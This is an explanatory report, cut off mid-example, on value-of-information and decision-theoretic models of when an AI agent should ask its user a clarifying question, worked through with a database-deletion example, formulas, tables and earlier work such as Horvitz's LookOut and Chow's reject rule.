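# Ask or Proceed: Value-of-Information Models of When an AI Agent Should Question Its User

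## What does an agent weigh when a request is unclear?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks for a user by writing text and taking actions, such as running commands or calling other software. Users rarely spell out everything the agent needs to know. When a request has more than one plausible reading, the agent can act on the most likely one or stop and ask. Value-of-information models treat this choice as a decision under uncertainty, comparing the burden a question would place on the user with the loss that the answer could prevent.

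Suppose a developer tells an agent to delete "the old staging database". (A staging database is a copy on which a team tests changes before releasing them.) Besides the one in use, the server holds two that fit the description. The first is three years old. The team created the second last year and replaced it last month, so it is "old" in the sense of "previous". The agent has permission to delete either.

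If the agent picks a database and guesses right, the job is done and the developer never has to think about it again. If it guesses wrong, it deletes data somebody wanted to keep and leaves the database that should have been deleted. A one-line question would remove that risk, but the developer may be in a meeting, which would delay the task for an hour, or may have handed over the job precisely to avoid dealing with it. If the rest of the conversation had already made the meaning plain, the question would only be a nuisance.

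Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, also start from these two errors, the mistaken action and the needless interruption. In their example, a request to book a flight to London leaves out the budget, the departure time and how many layovers the traveller will accept. They point out that a more capable model does not solve this. It may guess better from context, but if the context holds no clue, somebody has to supply the missing fact. According to *Agents' Last Doubt* (2026), unclear goals lead agents in practice to choose the wrong tool or to give a tool the wrong arguments. Deleting the wrong database is an error of the second kind. The command is valid but names the wrong database, so the server will report success.

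### The quantities in the decision

The user's *intent* is what the user wants. The agent cannot observe it, only the user's words and the circumstances. Each possible intent is an *interpretation*, and the agent's *belief* is the probability it assigns to each one. For example, it might think there is an 80 per cent chance that the user means the three-year-old database and a 20 per cent chance that the user means the one the team has just replaced.

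*Utility* is a number for how good an action is, given the user's intent. Deleting the three-year-old database has high utility if the developer meant that one and low utility otherwise. The *loss* is the difference in utility between the best available action and the one taken. The *stakes* are how much the user loses when the agent acts on a wrong interpretation, and they depend much more on the situation than on the wording of the request. If there is a backup from last night, the team might lose half an hour after a wrong deletion. Without a backup, it could lose weeks, even though the request and the agent's 80-to-20 belief are the same.

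Finally, the agent weighs the *cost of asking*, which is the time, attention and delay that a question imposes on the user. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) uses a cost function that covers the effort of reading a question and writing the answer, and users can set this function themselves. The cost must be in the same units as utility so that the agent can compare them. In the database example, both could be measured in hours of the developer's time.

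Dong and colleagues group these considerations into ambiguity, task risk and cognitive load. Ambiguity and risk matter only in combination. If the agent is certain which database the developer wants to delete, asking would prevent no harm, however valuable the data. Not knowing which database to delete first hardly matters if both are empty and due for removal anyway.

A question is worth asking when the loss the agent expects it to prevent is greater than the loss from interrupting the user. The expected gain from deciding after the answer instead of before it is called the *value of information*. It has an exact formula, but even stated in words the rule excludes some questions, because an answer prevents a loss only if it could change what the agent does. The developer might want the database gone to save money or to tidy up a list, and the agent has no reason to find out which, since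 both motives call for the same deletion. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues make a related point about their model, that serving the user well is a different problem from discovering exactly what the user had in mind, because outcomes can be better or worse by degrees.

### What only the user can settle

The agent can look up some of what it doesn't know about the databases, such as whether a backup exists or whether any program still connects to the three-year-old copy. Asking the developer would waste time, and the developer might well answer from memory and get it wrong. But the agent can't look up which database the developer has in mind, because no log records it.

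*Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows what happens when an agent confuses what it should ask the user with what it should look up. In the paper's example, a customer wants to move to a later flight. One agent sensibly asks about the customer's preference but also asks for a ticket number it could have retrieved with a tool, and the task stalls. Another retrieves the reservation and the available flights, never asks what "later" means, and books the wrong flight. The agent that succeeds asks the customer about their preference and uses its tools to check eligibility and availability.

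They also counted how often each kind of gap arises. Among 19,022 steps from τ-bench, a benchmark with retail and airline tasks, 89.1 per cent of the cases concerned information about the world and 10.9 per cent concerned information that only the user had. The exact split probably depends heavily on the customer service setting, where most of the work is looking up orders and checking policies. It also doesn't measure harm, since failing to ask about one preference can spoil a booking even after twenty correct lookups. Still, on tasks like these, an agent that asked the user about every doubt would mostly be asking for information it should seek elsewhere.

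To separate uncertainty about the user's goal from uncertainty about the world, Li and colleagues have a model propose several interpretations of the goal and work out which next action each would call for. The agent asks the user if the interpretations lead to different actions, and checks the world if the right action is unclear even under a fixed interpretation. Their system beat the strongest earlier method in their comparison while taking 2.17 fewer steps per task, although with a small language model it succeeded only 28.17 per cent of the time. They also trained the part of the system that writes the questions, so the separation may not account for all of the gain. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) makes the same division more crudely, with a prompt that tells the model to ask about intent and never about data that tools can retrieve.

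The system that Li and colleagues built settles doubts about the user's goal first, because what the agent needs to look up may depend on what the user wants. That seems right for the flight but is less clear for the databases. Reading the connection log takes a second and bothers nobody, and it might show that a colleague's test suite wrote to the three-year-old copy this morning. That fact about the world would also be evidence about the user's intent, since few developers ask to delete something their colleagues are using. Only the user can settle what the user wants, but the agent can often learn much about it before asking, and sometimes enough to make the question unnecessary.

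### Where the idea comes from

This reasoning is much older than language models. In *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961) wrote about business decisions in which a manager can act now or first pay for more information. In one example, a manager has a batch of machine parts with an unknown share of defects. The manager can send the batch straight to assembly or have every piece screened, and may inspect a sample before choosing. The sample has value only because it might change that choice. Raiffa and Schlaifer call this value minus the cost of taking the sample the net gain of sampling. The same structure applies to an agent, with its question as the sample and the user's answer as the result. They also note that costs and benefits can share a scale other than money, such as the number of patients cured or hours spent on research.

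Ronald Howard, an engineer at Stanford, illustrated the idea in his 1966 paper *Information Value Theory* with a company bidding for a contract. The company does not know what the work will cost or what its competitors' lowest bid is, and it must decide how much to pay a clairvoyant to reveal one or the other. With the probabilities Howard assumed, knowing the lowest rival bid is worth 27 times as much as knowing the company's own cost. Howard and Matheson (1984) reprint the paper in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*, along with a 1967 follow-up that restates this central example.

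In the example, knowing the rival's bid is worth 27 times as much as knowing the company's own cost because the company can do more with it. Once it knows the rival's bid, it can bid just below that, or stay out when the price is too low to be worth winning. Knowing its own cost lets it adjust its bid somewhat, but it must still guess whether it will win. The amount of uncertainty cannot explain the factor of 27, since the range of possible rival bids is only twice as wide as the range of possible costs.

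In the late 1990s the idea reached software assistants. Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, listed twelve principles for programs that share work with their users. One was that a program unsure of the user's intentions should be able to ask, while "considering the costs of potentially bothering a user needlessly". His test case was LookOut, a Microsoft research project that added a scheduling assistant to the Outlook mail program. When the user opened a message, a classifier trained on about 1,000 sorted emails estimated the probability that the user would want to schedule something. LookOut then did nothing, asked the user, or drafted an appointment, depending on that probability and the expected utility of each option. Horvitz used these utilities to derive the probabilities at which the program should switch between options.

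Unlike inspecting a batch of factory parts, asking a LookOut user for information interrupted that user. LookOut partly avoided this by opening the calendar at the most relevant week when it could not determine a day and time, and leaving the rest to the user. An agent unsure which of two databases to delete could likewise take both offline and delete neither.

LookOut had to deal with uncertainty about only one goal and had more or less one question to ask. A language-model agent may face any request, with an open-ended set of possible interpretations and questions. It may also need to ask several questions in a row, which calls for a model of repeated decisions (a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP). Both Dong and colleagues and Nguyen-Hien and colleagues take their theory from Howard and from Raiffa and Schlaifer. They use a language model to supply the inputs that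 a specialist had to write for earlier systems: the candidate intents, how likely each one is, and how the user would probably answer.

### What this adds to "ask if unsure"

A developer could tell the agent to ask whenever it is unsure, without calculating the value of information. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) uses a careful version of this rule. The agent must rate how underspecified the request is from 0 to 1 and ask if the rating reaches a set threshold. It also considers whether a real user would be happy with any valid option, which should prevent some pointless questions. But the rating doesn't account for the consequences of a wrong guess, so the agent treats a half-specified request to delete a database the same as a half-specified request to choose a font.

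Lowering the threshold for dangerous tools would help, but someone would then have to justify the new number, and any good justification will be about the stakes and the burden of asking. Horvitz noted that designers and users can set such thresholds directly, but that they then assume utilities without stating them. Raiffa and Schlaifer were more critical of unexamined cut-offs, complaining that statisticians treated .05 and .95 with superstitious awe.

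Design guidelines tend to have the opposite gap, in that they leave out the cost of asking. *ADEPTS* (2025), a framework of capabilities that agents should have, recommends clarifying "whenever uncertainty could alter the outcome". This ties the decision to ask to its consequences, but almost any uncertainty could alter the outcome slightly. Because the recommendation includes no cost of asking to weigh against a slight improvement, an agent that followed it literally would rarely start work.

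The decision-theoretic rule makes more specific predictions, so it can be tested. If the agent's belief stays at 80 to 20 but the backup is removed, the agent should become more willing to ask. If the developer is busier, it should become less willing. It should also prefer a question whose answer would change which database it deletes over one whose answer would not, even if the latter would teach it more about the developer. Researchers can vary each of these factors separately and observe what an agent does. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues object to ordinary step-by-step reasoning by language models on this ground, saying that it lacks a "normative standard" for when to clarify.

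The rule doesn't guarantee good behaviour, because it takes its inputs as given. Raiffa and Schlaifer acknowledged that their method finds the course of action consistent with a decision maker's own probabilities and preferences, and that it starts only after somebody has chosen, by intuition, which courses of action to consider. The rule is also limited to the interpretations the agent has thought of, so an agent that never notices the second database will assign all its probability to the first, find no value in asking, and delete it.

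## How is the value of a question calculated?

The two staging databases can illustrate every step of the calculation. Database A is the three-year-old copy, and database B is the one the team replaced last month. In this example, something in the conversation has raised the agent's belief that A is the one to delete from 80 to 90 per cent. Measured in a common unit, such as minutes of the developer's time, the loss is 0 for deleting the right database, 100 for deleting the wrong one, and 2 for asking a question.

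### Acting now and acting after the answer

The agent's belief b gives each possible intent θ a probability b(θ), and U(θ, a) is the utility of action a if the user's intent is θ. The expected utility of an action weights its utility under each intent by the probability of that intent:

EU(a | b) = Σ_θ b(θ) U(θ, a)

An agent that must act now can do no better than take the action with the highest expected utility, so the value of acting now is

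V(b) = max_a EU(a | b)

Deleting A has an expected utility of 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × (−100) = −10, and deleting B has an expected utility of −90. The agent would delete A, so V(b) = −10.

Now suppose the agent puts a question q to the developer first. Each possible answer y would change its belief by Bayes' rule. The new probability of an intent depends on how likely the intent was before and how likely a user with that intent would be to give that answer:

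b_y(θ) = b(θ) p(y | q, θ) / p(y | q, b)

The denominator is the overall probability of hearing y. After hearing it, the agent would again take the best available action, which is worth V(b_y). The agent doesn't yet know which answer it will get, so it averages over all of them:

V_post(b, q) = Σ_y p(y | q, b) V(b_y)

The value of information and the net value then follow by subtraction:

VoI(q) = V_post(b, q) − V(b)

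Net VoI(q) = VoI(q) − c

Dong and colleagues write the calculation this way. Under their rule, the agent works out the net VoI of every question it is considering and asks the one with the highest net VoI if that is above zero. Otherwise it acts.

If the developer's answer is always right, the agent hears "A" nine times in ten and deletes A, and hears "B" one time in ten and deletes B. It never loses anything, so V_post is 0 and the VoI is 0 − (−10) = 10. The net VoI is 8, so the agent should ask.

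All of that 10 comes from the one case in ten where the developer says "B". In the other nine, the developer spends 2 to tell the agent to do what it would have done anyway. So most of the questions the agent asks under this rule will look unnecessary afterwards, and a user who judges the agent by those alone will think it asks too many questions.

Papers define "value of information" slightly differently. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues use it for the expected reward after the answer, before subtracting anything. They then check whether this reward, minus the costs of the exchange, exceeds the value of acting without asking, so the decision is the same under either definition.

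### When the answer may be wrong

A developer who is in a meeting may mix up the names and type the wrong one. Suppose the answer names the right database 95 per cent of the time, whichever one the developer wants. The agent then receives the answer "A" with probability 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.86, and "B" with probability 0.14.

If the answer is "A", the agent is 99.4 per cent sure of A, deletes it, and expects to lose 0.6. If the answer is "B", the agent is only 67.9 per cent sure of B, because developers who want A are so much more common that their rare slips account for about a third of "B" answers. Deleting B is still the better choice, but the agent expects to lose 32.1. The average loss, weighted by the probability of each answer, is 5, so the VoI has fallen from 10 to 5 and the net VoI from 8 to 3.

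At 90 per cent reliability the VoI is zero. If the agent hears "B", the developer is equally likely to want A or B, because slips by developers who want A are as common as correct answers from developers who want B. Either deletion would lose 50 on average, so the agent may as well delete A, as it would have done without asking. At lower reliability, the agent should delete A whatever it hears, so the developer has spent 2 on an answer that cannot change what the agent does.

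| How often the answer is right | Expected loss after asking | VoI | Net VoI (c = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 10 | 8 |
| 95% | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| 92% | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| 90% | 10 | 0 | −2 |
| 80% | 10 | 0 | −2 |

A formula gives these numbers more quickly. Suppose e is the chance that the agent's own best guess is wrong, ε is the chance that the answer is wrong, and L is the loss from a mistake. An agent that follows the answer is wrong exactly when the answer is wrong, so the VoI is L × (e − ε) when ε is smaller than e, and zero otherwise. The better the agent's own guess, the more reliable the answer has to be for asking to help. If a developer is right 90 per cent of the time, the VoI is zero for an agent that is already 90 per cent sure, but 30 for an agent at 60–40 when L is 100.

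Hossain, Shayoni and Morol (2026), in *CAPTURE*, prove a general version of this for a different problem. Their agent remembers a user's preferences and must decide whether to accept a new statement that contradicts them, reject it or ask the user. The statement may reflect a real change of mind, or an attacker may have planted it. They set the loss from either mistake to 1 and the loss from asking to κ. Among policies that act on whatever the user answers, the best one asks when e exceeds κ + ε. In the database example κ is 2/100, so asking is worthwhile as long as the answer is wrong less than 8 per cent of the time, which matches the 92 per cent row of the table. Hossain and colleagues note that they assume the accuracy of the answers, so the theorem isn't evidence about how accurate real users are.

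The proof also requires the answer to be equally reliable whether the user wants A or B. In the database example, if the developer answers wrongly one time in ten, but only when they want B, the errors reduce the answer's value by 0.1 × 0.1 × 100 = 1 on average, leaving it at 9. If they make these errors only when they want A, the reduction is 0.9 × 0.1 × 100 = 9, and the answer is worth 1, too little to justify asking. An agent should therefore give the most weight to errors from users who want what it already expects.

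The value of an answer also depends on the agent's other options. Adding a cautious option lowers the value of a good answer and can raise the value of a poor one. Suppose the agent can take both databases offline and delete neither, for a loss of 4 whichever one the developer meant. The expected loss from acting without asking falls from 10 to 4, so a perfect answer is now worth only 4. The 90 per cent reliable answer, which was worth nothing before, is now worth about 2.3, because the agent is sure enough to delete A after hearing "A" and can take both offline after hearing "B" instead of deleting one at 50–50 odds.

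### The most a question could be worth

An answer that revealed the user's intent completely would let the agent take the best action for every θ. The value of such an answer is the *expected value of perfect information*, or EVPI:

EVPI = Σ_θ b(θ) max_a U(θ, a) − max_a Σ_θ b(θ) U(θ, a)

The two terms differ only in the position of the maximum. In the left-hand term, the agent learns the intent before it chooses an action, so the maximum is inside the sum. In the right-hand term, the agent has to choose one action for all the intents, so the maximum is outside the sum.

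The left-hand term doesn't depend on which action the agent takes now, so it can move inside the other maximum, which turns the formula into

EVPI = min_a Σ_θ b(θ) [max_a′ U(θ, a′) − U(θ, a)]

The term in brackets is the loss, or regret, from taking action a when the intent is θ. EVPI is therefore the expected regret of the best action the agent can take now. In the example, the agent loses 0.1 × 100 = 10 on average by deleting A, so EVPI is 10. An agent can compute EVPI before it has thought of any questions.

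No question can be worth more than the EVPI. After any answer y, the agent takes one action for all the intents that are still possible. An agent that knew the intent could take the same action or sometimes a better one, so V(b_y) can't exceed that agent's expected value. Averaging over the answers gives VoI(q) ≤ EVPI for every q.

This bound can let the agent rule out asking before it considers how to phrase a question. If a backup cuts the loss from a wrong deletion to 15, the expected regret is 1.5. That is less than the 2 it would lose by asking, so the agent can delete A straight away. An EVPI of 10 shows that the information is worth having, but not that a question would obtain it, because the developer may have forgotten which database they meant.

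*Learning to Ask Good Questions* (Rao and Daumé, 2018) applied the idea to clarifying questions some years before language models could work as agents. It used StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer websites where people often reply to a post by asking for a missing detail. A question's value depends on how useful each possible answer would be, weighted by how likely that answer is. In the paper's example, someone needs help configuring a computer that runs Ubuntu, an operating system. Asking for the Ubuntu version is useful, but asking who made the wifi card isn't, because no likely answer would help. Asking whether the person runs one exact version with one exact kernel isn't much use either, since the reply will probably be "no", which reveals very little.

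For each post, Rao and Daumé's program found the ten most similar posts in a collection of about 77,000, always including the post itself. It used the questions people had asked about those posts as candidates, and the replies as possible answers. Neural networks estimated how likely each answer was and how much more complete it would make the post. The program then ranked the questions by their average improvement, weighted by the likelihood of each answer. Rao and Daumé call this average EVPI, but it is closer to what this report calls V_post, because they don't subtract the value of acting now. Subtracting it would lower every question's score by the same amount, so the ranking wouldn't change, but without that step the score can't show whether even the best question is worth asking.

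Rao and Daumé tested the ranking on 500 posts, and two experts in Unix systems judged each one. For 27.7 per cent of the posts, at least one expert had picked the program's top-ranked question as the best. The figure was 25.2 per cent for a neural network with the same inputs but without the averaging over alternative answers, and 17.5 per cent for a random order. When Rao and Daumé took out the question that somebody had asked about the post, the differences between the neural models were no longer statistically significant. The formula seems to have helped a little at most. The test was also hard for the program, because the experts seldom agreed on a single best question, and because the program learned its "utility" from which questions people had asked, which is only a rough guide to which answers helped.

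### Why a free answer cannot hurt on average

Without a penalty for asking, VoI is never negative. The agent can always ignore the answer and take the action it would have taken anyway, which gives it V(b) on average. If it switches only when the answer makes another action look better, its expected value cannot fall below V(b).

A graph of the two-database case shows when the gain is zero. The belief is the probability p that the developer means A. Deleting A has an expected utility of −100(1 − p), a line that rises with p, and deleting B has an expected utility of −100p, a line that falls. V(b) is the higher of the two lines at each value of p, which makes a V-shaped curve with its lowest point, −50, at p = 0.5.

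An answer moves the agent from p = 0.9 to another point on the curve, and the possible points average out to 0.9. If the answer is 95 per cent reliable, the possible points are 0.994 and 0.321, one on each arm of the V. The straight line joining them is 5 above the curve at p = 0.9, and this gap is the VoI. If the answer is 80 per cent reliable, the points are 0.973 and 0.692. Both lie on the right-hand arm, where deleting A is best, so the line between them runs along the curve and the VoI is zero.

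The general proof, which Nguyen-Hien and colleagues give in an appendix, has the same shape. Each action's expected utility is linear in the belief, and the maximum of linear functions is convex, meaning that it curves upward like the V. Under Bayes' rule, the beliefs after the possible answers average out to the belief before: Σ_y p(y | q, b) b_y = b. Jensen's inequality, which holds that the average of a convex function is at least the function's value at the average, then gives

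Σ_y p(y | q, b) V(b_y) ≥ V(b)

Philosophers usually credit this result to the statistician I. J. Good, who published a proof in 1967. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) identifies a neglected 1931 paper by Hosiasson as a forerunner of Good's argument. Frank Ramsey had also proved that free information is valuable in expectation, in a note published after his death as *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (Ramsey, 1990).

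The result depends on several assumptions, and an AI agent can violate most of them. One is that the agent is free to ignore the answer. If a designer makes the agent obey whatever the developer types, an answer that is right 80 per cent of the time leads to an average loss of 20, twice what the agent would lose by not asking.

The agent's beliefs must also be consistent, meaning that its beliefs after the possible answers must average out to its belief before asking. Suppose a language model assigns 90 per cent to A now but, when prompted to simulate the developer's answer, assigns 85 per cent to A whichever answer it simulates. It will compute an expected loss of 10 before asking and 15 after, and so a VoI of −5. That negative value results entirely from the inconsistency in the model's estimates.

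The agent doesn't have to be certain of what it has learned. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extends Good's argument to people who learn something only with some probability and revise their beliefs accordingly. However, according to *Can free evidence be bad?*, the theorem fails for agents without exact probabilities, such as one that will only put a probability between 60 and 95 per cent, at least under the plausible rules for deciding with such beliefs. It is debatable how much this matters for software that has to produce a number anyway.

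Asking must change only what the agent knows. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues state explicitly that the available actions and the utility of each must stay the same. If the team allows deletions only before noon and the developer replies at one o'clock, deletion is no longer available when the answer arrives. A designer can include a predictable delay in the cost c, but a question that removes options changes the decision problem itself. The blog post *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* (2021) calls Good's general conclusion "clearly false" because of what the proof presupposes.

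Language models usually write a new list of candidate actions after each answer, and the new list may be worse than the old one. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues give a formula that limits the expected shortfall from the best possible action. Suppose utilities span a range of 100 and each candidate has at least an even chance of coming within 1 of the best possible action. With five independent candidates, the limit is 1 + 99 × (1/2)⁵, or about 4.1, so a perfect answer in the database example would still be worth at least 5.9. With a single candidate, the limit is 50.5, which is too high to be a useful guarantee, although the agent may do well in practice.

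### How information gain differs

Many methods for choosing questions leave utilities out and measure how much an answer would reduce the agent's uncertainty. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, which is zero when the agent is sure and largest when all intents are equally likely:

H(b) = −Σ_θ b(θ) log₂ b(θ)

The information gain of a question, measured in bits, is the current entropy minus the average entropy after the answer. In *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, Lindley (1956) took this measure from Claude Shannon's work on communication and used it to compare and design experiments. He meant it for experiments that aim to learn about the world rather than to reach a decision.

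Information gain and VoI can disagree badly when the agent has a decision to make, such as which database to delete. Suppose the agent is 90 per cent sure that the developer means database A, but doesn't know why the developer wants it deleted. It considers four reasons equally likely: saving money, tidying up, preparing an audit or freeing a name for reuse. The reason has no bearing on which database the developer means. Asking for the reason would bring 2 bits of information, while asking which database to delete would bring only 0.47 bits. An agent that maximised information gain would therefore ask for the reason, then delete A with the same one-in-ten chance of being wrong. The VoI of that question is zero, while the VoI of asking which database to delete is 10.

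An answer from the developer who is right 90 per cent of the time also provides 0.21 bits of information, even though it is too unreliable to change what the agent does. Information gain also does not depend on the stakes. It stays at 0.47 bits for the database question whether a wrong deletion loses 100 or 1. For this reason, Dong and colleagues and Nguyen-Hien and colleagues both reject it as a basis for deciding whether to ask. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also tested it against VoI in experiments.

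Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also show that information gain is a special case of VoI. This is the case when the agent's only task is to report how likely each intent is, and its utility is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the true one. The agent's best report is then its actual belief, its value of acting now is −H(b), and the VoI of a question equals the information gain. Information gain is therefore the right measure for an agent that only has to describe the user's intent, and it becomes less suitable the more the agent's task differs from that.

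Information gain is still useful because it requires only the agent's beliefs about the user's intent. Computing VoI also requires estimates of how bad each action would be under each intent, and for many requests those estimates are unreliable. Information gain also suits conversations that take place before anyone knows what decisions the agent will face, such as when it joins a team and asks how the team works. A calculation that considers only the current task assigns zero value to an answer that doesn't affect that task, even though the answer may change many later decisions.

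The entropy-based measure leaves out utilities, but it still depends on how finely someone has divided the intents. If the agent splits "saving money" into ten possible budgets, the entropy over intents rises and questions about budgets look more informative, even though the split changes no action. VoI stays the same under such a split because it counts only distinctions that matter to an action.

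The agent can include later tasks in the VoI if it has even a rough idea of what they will be. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that the developer will want advice on storage next week, that the right advice depends on whether the aim is to save money, and that wrong advice would lose 40. The agent assigns a 25 per cent probability to that aim, so without asking it would expect to lose 0.25 × 40 = 10 if the task came up. Asking for the reason today is therefore worth 0.3 × 10 = 3, which is more than the penalty for asking.

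## How do the stakes decide whether to ask?

When every mistake loses the same amount, the calculation reduces to a simple rule. Suppose the agent's best interpretation has probability p, any wrong action loses L, and the user's answer is always right. An agent that acts now expects to lose (1 − p)L. An agent that asks loses only c, the cost of asking. It should therefore ask when

(1 − p)L > c, which is the same as p < 1 − c/L

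The right-hand side is a confidence threshold that moves with the stakes. The ratio c/L is the largest chance of error the agent should accept without asking. With c = 2, as in the database example, the thresholds are:

| Loss from a wrong action (L) | Largest acceptable chance of error | Ask when confidence is below |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40% | 0.60 |
| 20 | 10% | 0.90 |
| 100 | 2% | 0.98 |
| 1,000 | 0.2% | 0.998 |

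An agent that is 95 per cent sure which database to delete should go ahead if last night's backup limits the loss from a mistake to 20, but should ask if the loss would be 100. The agent also needs less confidence to proceed when asking is more disruptive. If the developer is in a meeting and the interruption counts as a loss of 20, the confidence threshold for risking a loss of 100 drops from 0.98 to 0.80.

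Suppose the same agent is also choosing a font for a status page. It is 80 per cent sure about the font, and a wrong choice loses 5. It is 95 per cent sure about deleting a database with no backup, where a mistake would lose 1,000. Choosing the font without asking loses 1 on average, less than the 2 lost by asking a question. Deleting the database without asking loses 50 on average. So the agent should ask about the deletion but not the font, even though it is more confident about the deletion. No fixed confidence threshold produces this behaviour, because it would have to be no higher than 0.80 for the agent to choose the font without asking and higher than 0.95 for it to ask about the deletion.

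Dong and colleagues call fixed thresholds brittle because someone has to retune them for each task and each cost of asking. To vary the stakes, they paired an animal-guessing game, where a correct answer is worth 1, with a medical diagnosis task, where it is worth 10. At the same cost per question, the agent should tolerate a tenth as much risk of error in the diagnosis task as in the game.

If the user has a chance ε of answering wrongly, the threshold falls by ε, to 1 − c/L − ε. When ε is 2 per cent, the threshold can't exceed 0.98 however high the stakes, so another casual question may not help when the potential loss is very large. The agent then needs a more reliable answer, which it could get by asking the developer to type the database's full name, or a way to reduce the loss, such as making a backup first.

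### An older rule for declining to decide

*On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) derives the same threshold for pattern recognition programs that can either classify an input or reject it, leaving the decision to something or someone else. The optimal program rejects an input when the expected loss from classifying it is greater than the loss from rejecting it. If a wrong label has a loss of 1 and rejection has a loss of c, the program should classify only when one class has a probability above 1 − c. This becomes the agent's rule if c is the loss from asking a question, measured in units of L.

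The rule doesn't require an exact probability. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that if c is 0.2, the program only has to know that the probability is above 0.8, not whether it is 0.88 or 0.96. Rough probabilities may therefore be enough when the stakes are low, but at a loss of 1,000 the agent has to tell 0.997 from 0.999.

Chow also showed that the error rate can be calculated from the rejection rate. Suppose a designer raises the acceptable chance of error from 2 to 3 per cent, and the agent acts on 100 requests it would previously have asked about. Each of those requests has a 2 to 3 per cent chance of going wrong, so the change adds two or three mistakes. The designer can work this out without knowing what the users wanted, but only if the agent's probabilities are right. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer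 gives the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. An agent could similarly require more confidence before deleting than before archiving.

A program that rejects an input is finished with it, whereas an agent that asks about it gets an answer and carries on. Chow's rule therefore doesn't account for unreliable answers unless the designer includes the resulting mistakes in the cost of rejection. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) describes a version in which this cost varies from case to case, just as the cost of asking a developer would depend on whether they were in a meeting.

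### When one mistake is worse than the other

The threshold 1 − c/L applies when all mistakes are equally bad. Suppose they aren't, and the developer has asked the agent to "get rid of" a database, which could mean deleting it or archiving it. The agent thinks there is a 90 per cent chance the developer means delete. Deleting a database the developer wanted to archive loses 100, while archiving one the developer wanted to delete loses 5, for storage and later clean-up.

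| Action | If the user means delete (90%) | If the user means archive (10%) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 0 | 100 | 10 |
| Archive | 5 | 0 | 4.5 |

The agent should archive the database, even though it is fairly sure the developer wants it deleted. If asking adds a loss of 5, the agent should archive without asking, because even a perfect answer could reduce its expected loss by only 4.5. An agent that used the loss of 100 to compute a confidence threshold of 0.95 would ask, because it is only 90 per cent confident. That would be a mistake, because the agent would be comparing asking with deleting, when archiving is the better alternative.

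For other beliefs, let p be the probability that the developer means delete. Archiving loses 5p on average and deleting loses 100(1 − p). The two are equal at p = 0.952, where both lose 4.76. An answer can save the agent no more than this on average, so asking is never worthwhile if it loses 5. If asking loses 2, the agent should archive when p is below 0.40, ask when p is between 0.40 and 0.98 (which now includes 90 per cent), and delete when p is above 0.98.

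A cautious default can replace a question, but which default is cautious depends on the losses. If the database holds personal records that the company has a legal duty to erase, the loss from archiving it by mistake might be 80 instead of 5. The average loss would then be 72 for archiving and 10 for deleting. Deleting would be the better guess, but the agent should ask first. A designer who labels deletion "dangerous" and archiving "safe" for every request will get this case wrong.

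### Nothing, a question or an action

Horvitz made the same comparison for LookOut, the scheduling assistant, using a graph like the one for the two databases. The horizontal axis is the probability that the user wants to schedule something, and each option is a straight line. The program should take the option whose line is highest at the estimated probability.

Horvitz put utilities on a scale from 0 to 1. The following values are made up, but they have the pattern he describes:

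| Option | User wants to schedule | User does not |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Ask | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Draft an appointment | 1.0 | 0.4 |

At probability p, the expected utilities are 1 − 0.7p for doing nothing, 0.8 + 0.1p for asking and 0.4 + 0.6p for drafting. Doing nothing and asking have equal utility at p = 0.25, and asking and drafting have equal utility at p = 0.80. LookOut should therefore do nothing below 0.25, ask between 0.25 and 0.80, and draft the appointment above 0.80. Asking is never the best option when the program is sure either way, but it is best in the middle range because it does fairly well in both cases.

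In this example, a question lowers utility by 0.1 when the user wants to schedule something, since an appointment would have been welcome anyway, and by 0.2 when the user doesn't, since the question is then only a distraction. Horvitz's scheme can express that difference, which a single c can't, but it treats the whole exchange as one outcome and doesn't model how informative the answer is.

The thresholds shift with the user's circumstances. Horvitz notes that an unwanted action does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else. If that lowers the utility of an unwanted draft from 0.4 to 0, LookOut should draft only when the probability that the user wants to schedule is at least 89 per cent. A large screen lowers this threshold, because a new window is less likely to cover what the user is reading. Failing to help does more harm when the user is in a hurry. If the utility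 of doing nothing for a user who wants to schedule falls from 0.3 to 0.1, LookOut should start asking at a probability of 20 per cent instead of 25.

In *Proactive Service Agents*, a survey of agents that can offer help without a request, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) extend the graph to any number of options. The best choice can change only where two lines cross at the top of the graph, and an option whose line is never on top can be ignored. They warn against using a fixed threshold for the probability that the user needs help, because an agent should treat two users who are equally likely to need help differently if it has a good suggestion for one and a risky one for the other. They also count waiting as an option with its own value, since an agent that stays silent can learn more and step in later. An agent with an explicit request from a developer has less reason to wait, because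 waiting delays the task.

### Guaranteeing an error rate instead

A designer who can't put numbers on the losses might prefer to set a limit on how often the agent may be wrong. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) takes this approach with KnowNo, a system for robots that follow spoken or written instructions. KnowNo uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that produces a set of options with a known chance of including the right one.

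In one example, someone tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter. A language model writes four possible next steps, and the system adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then answers a multiple-choice question about which option is right, and the probability it gives each letter becomes that option's score.

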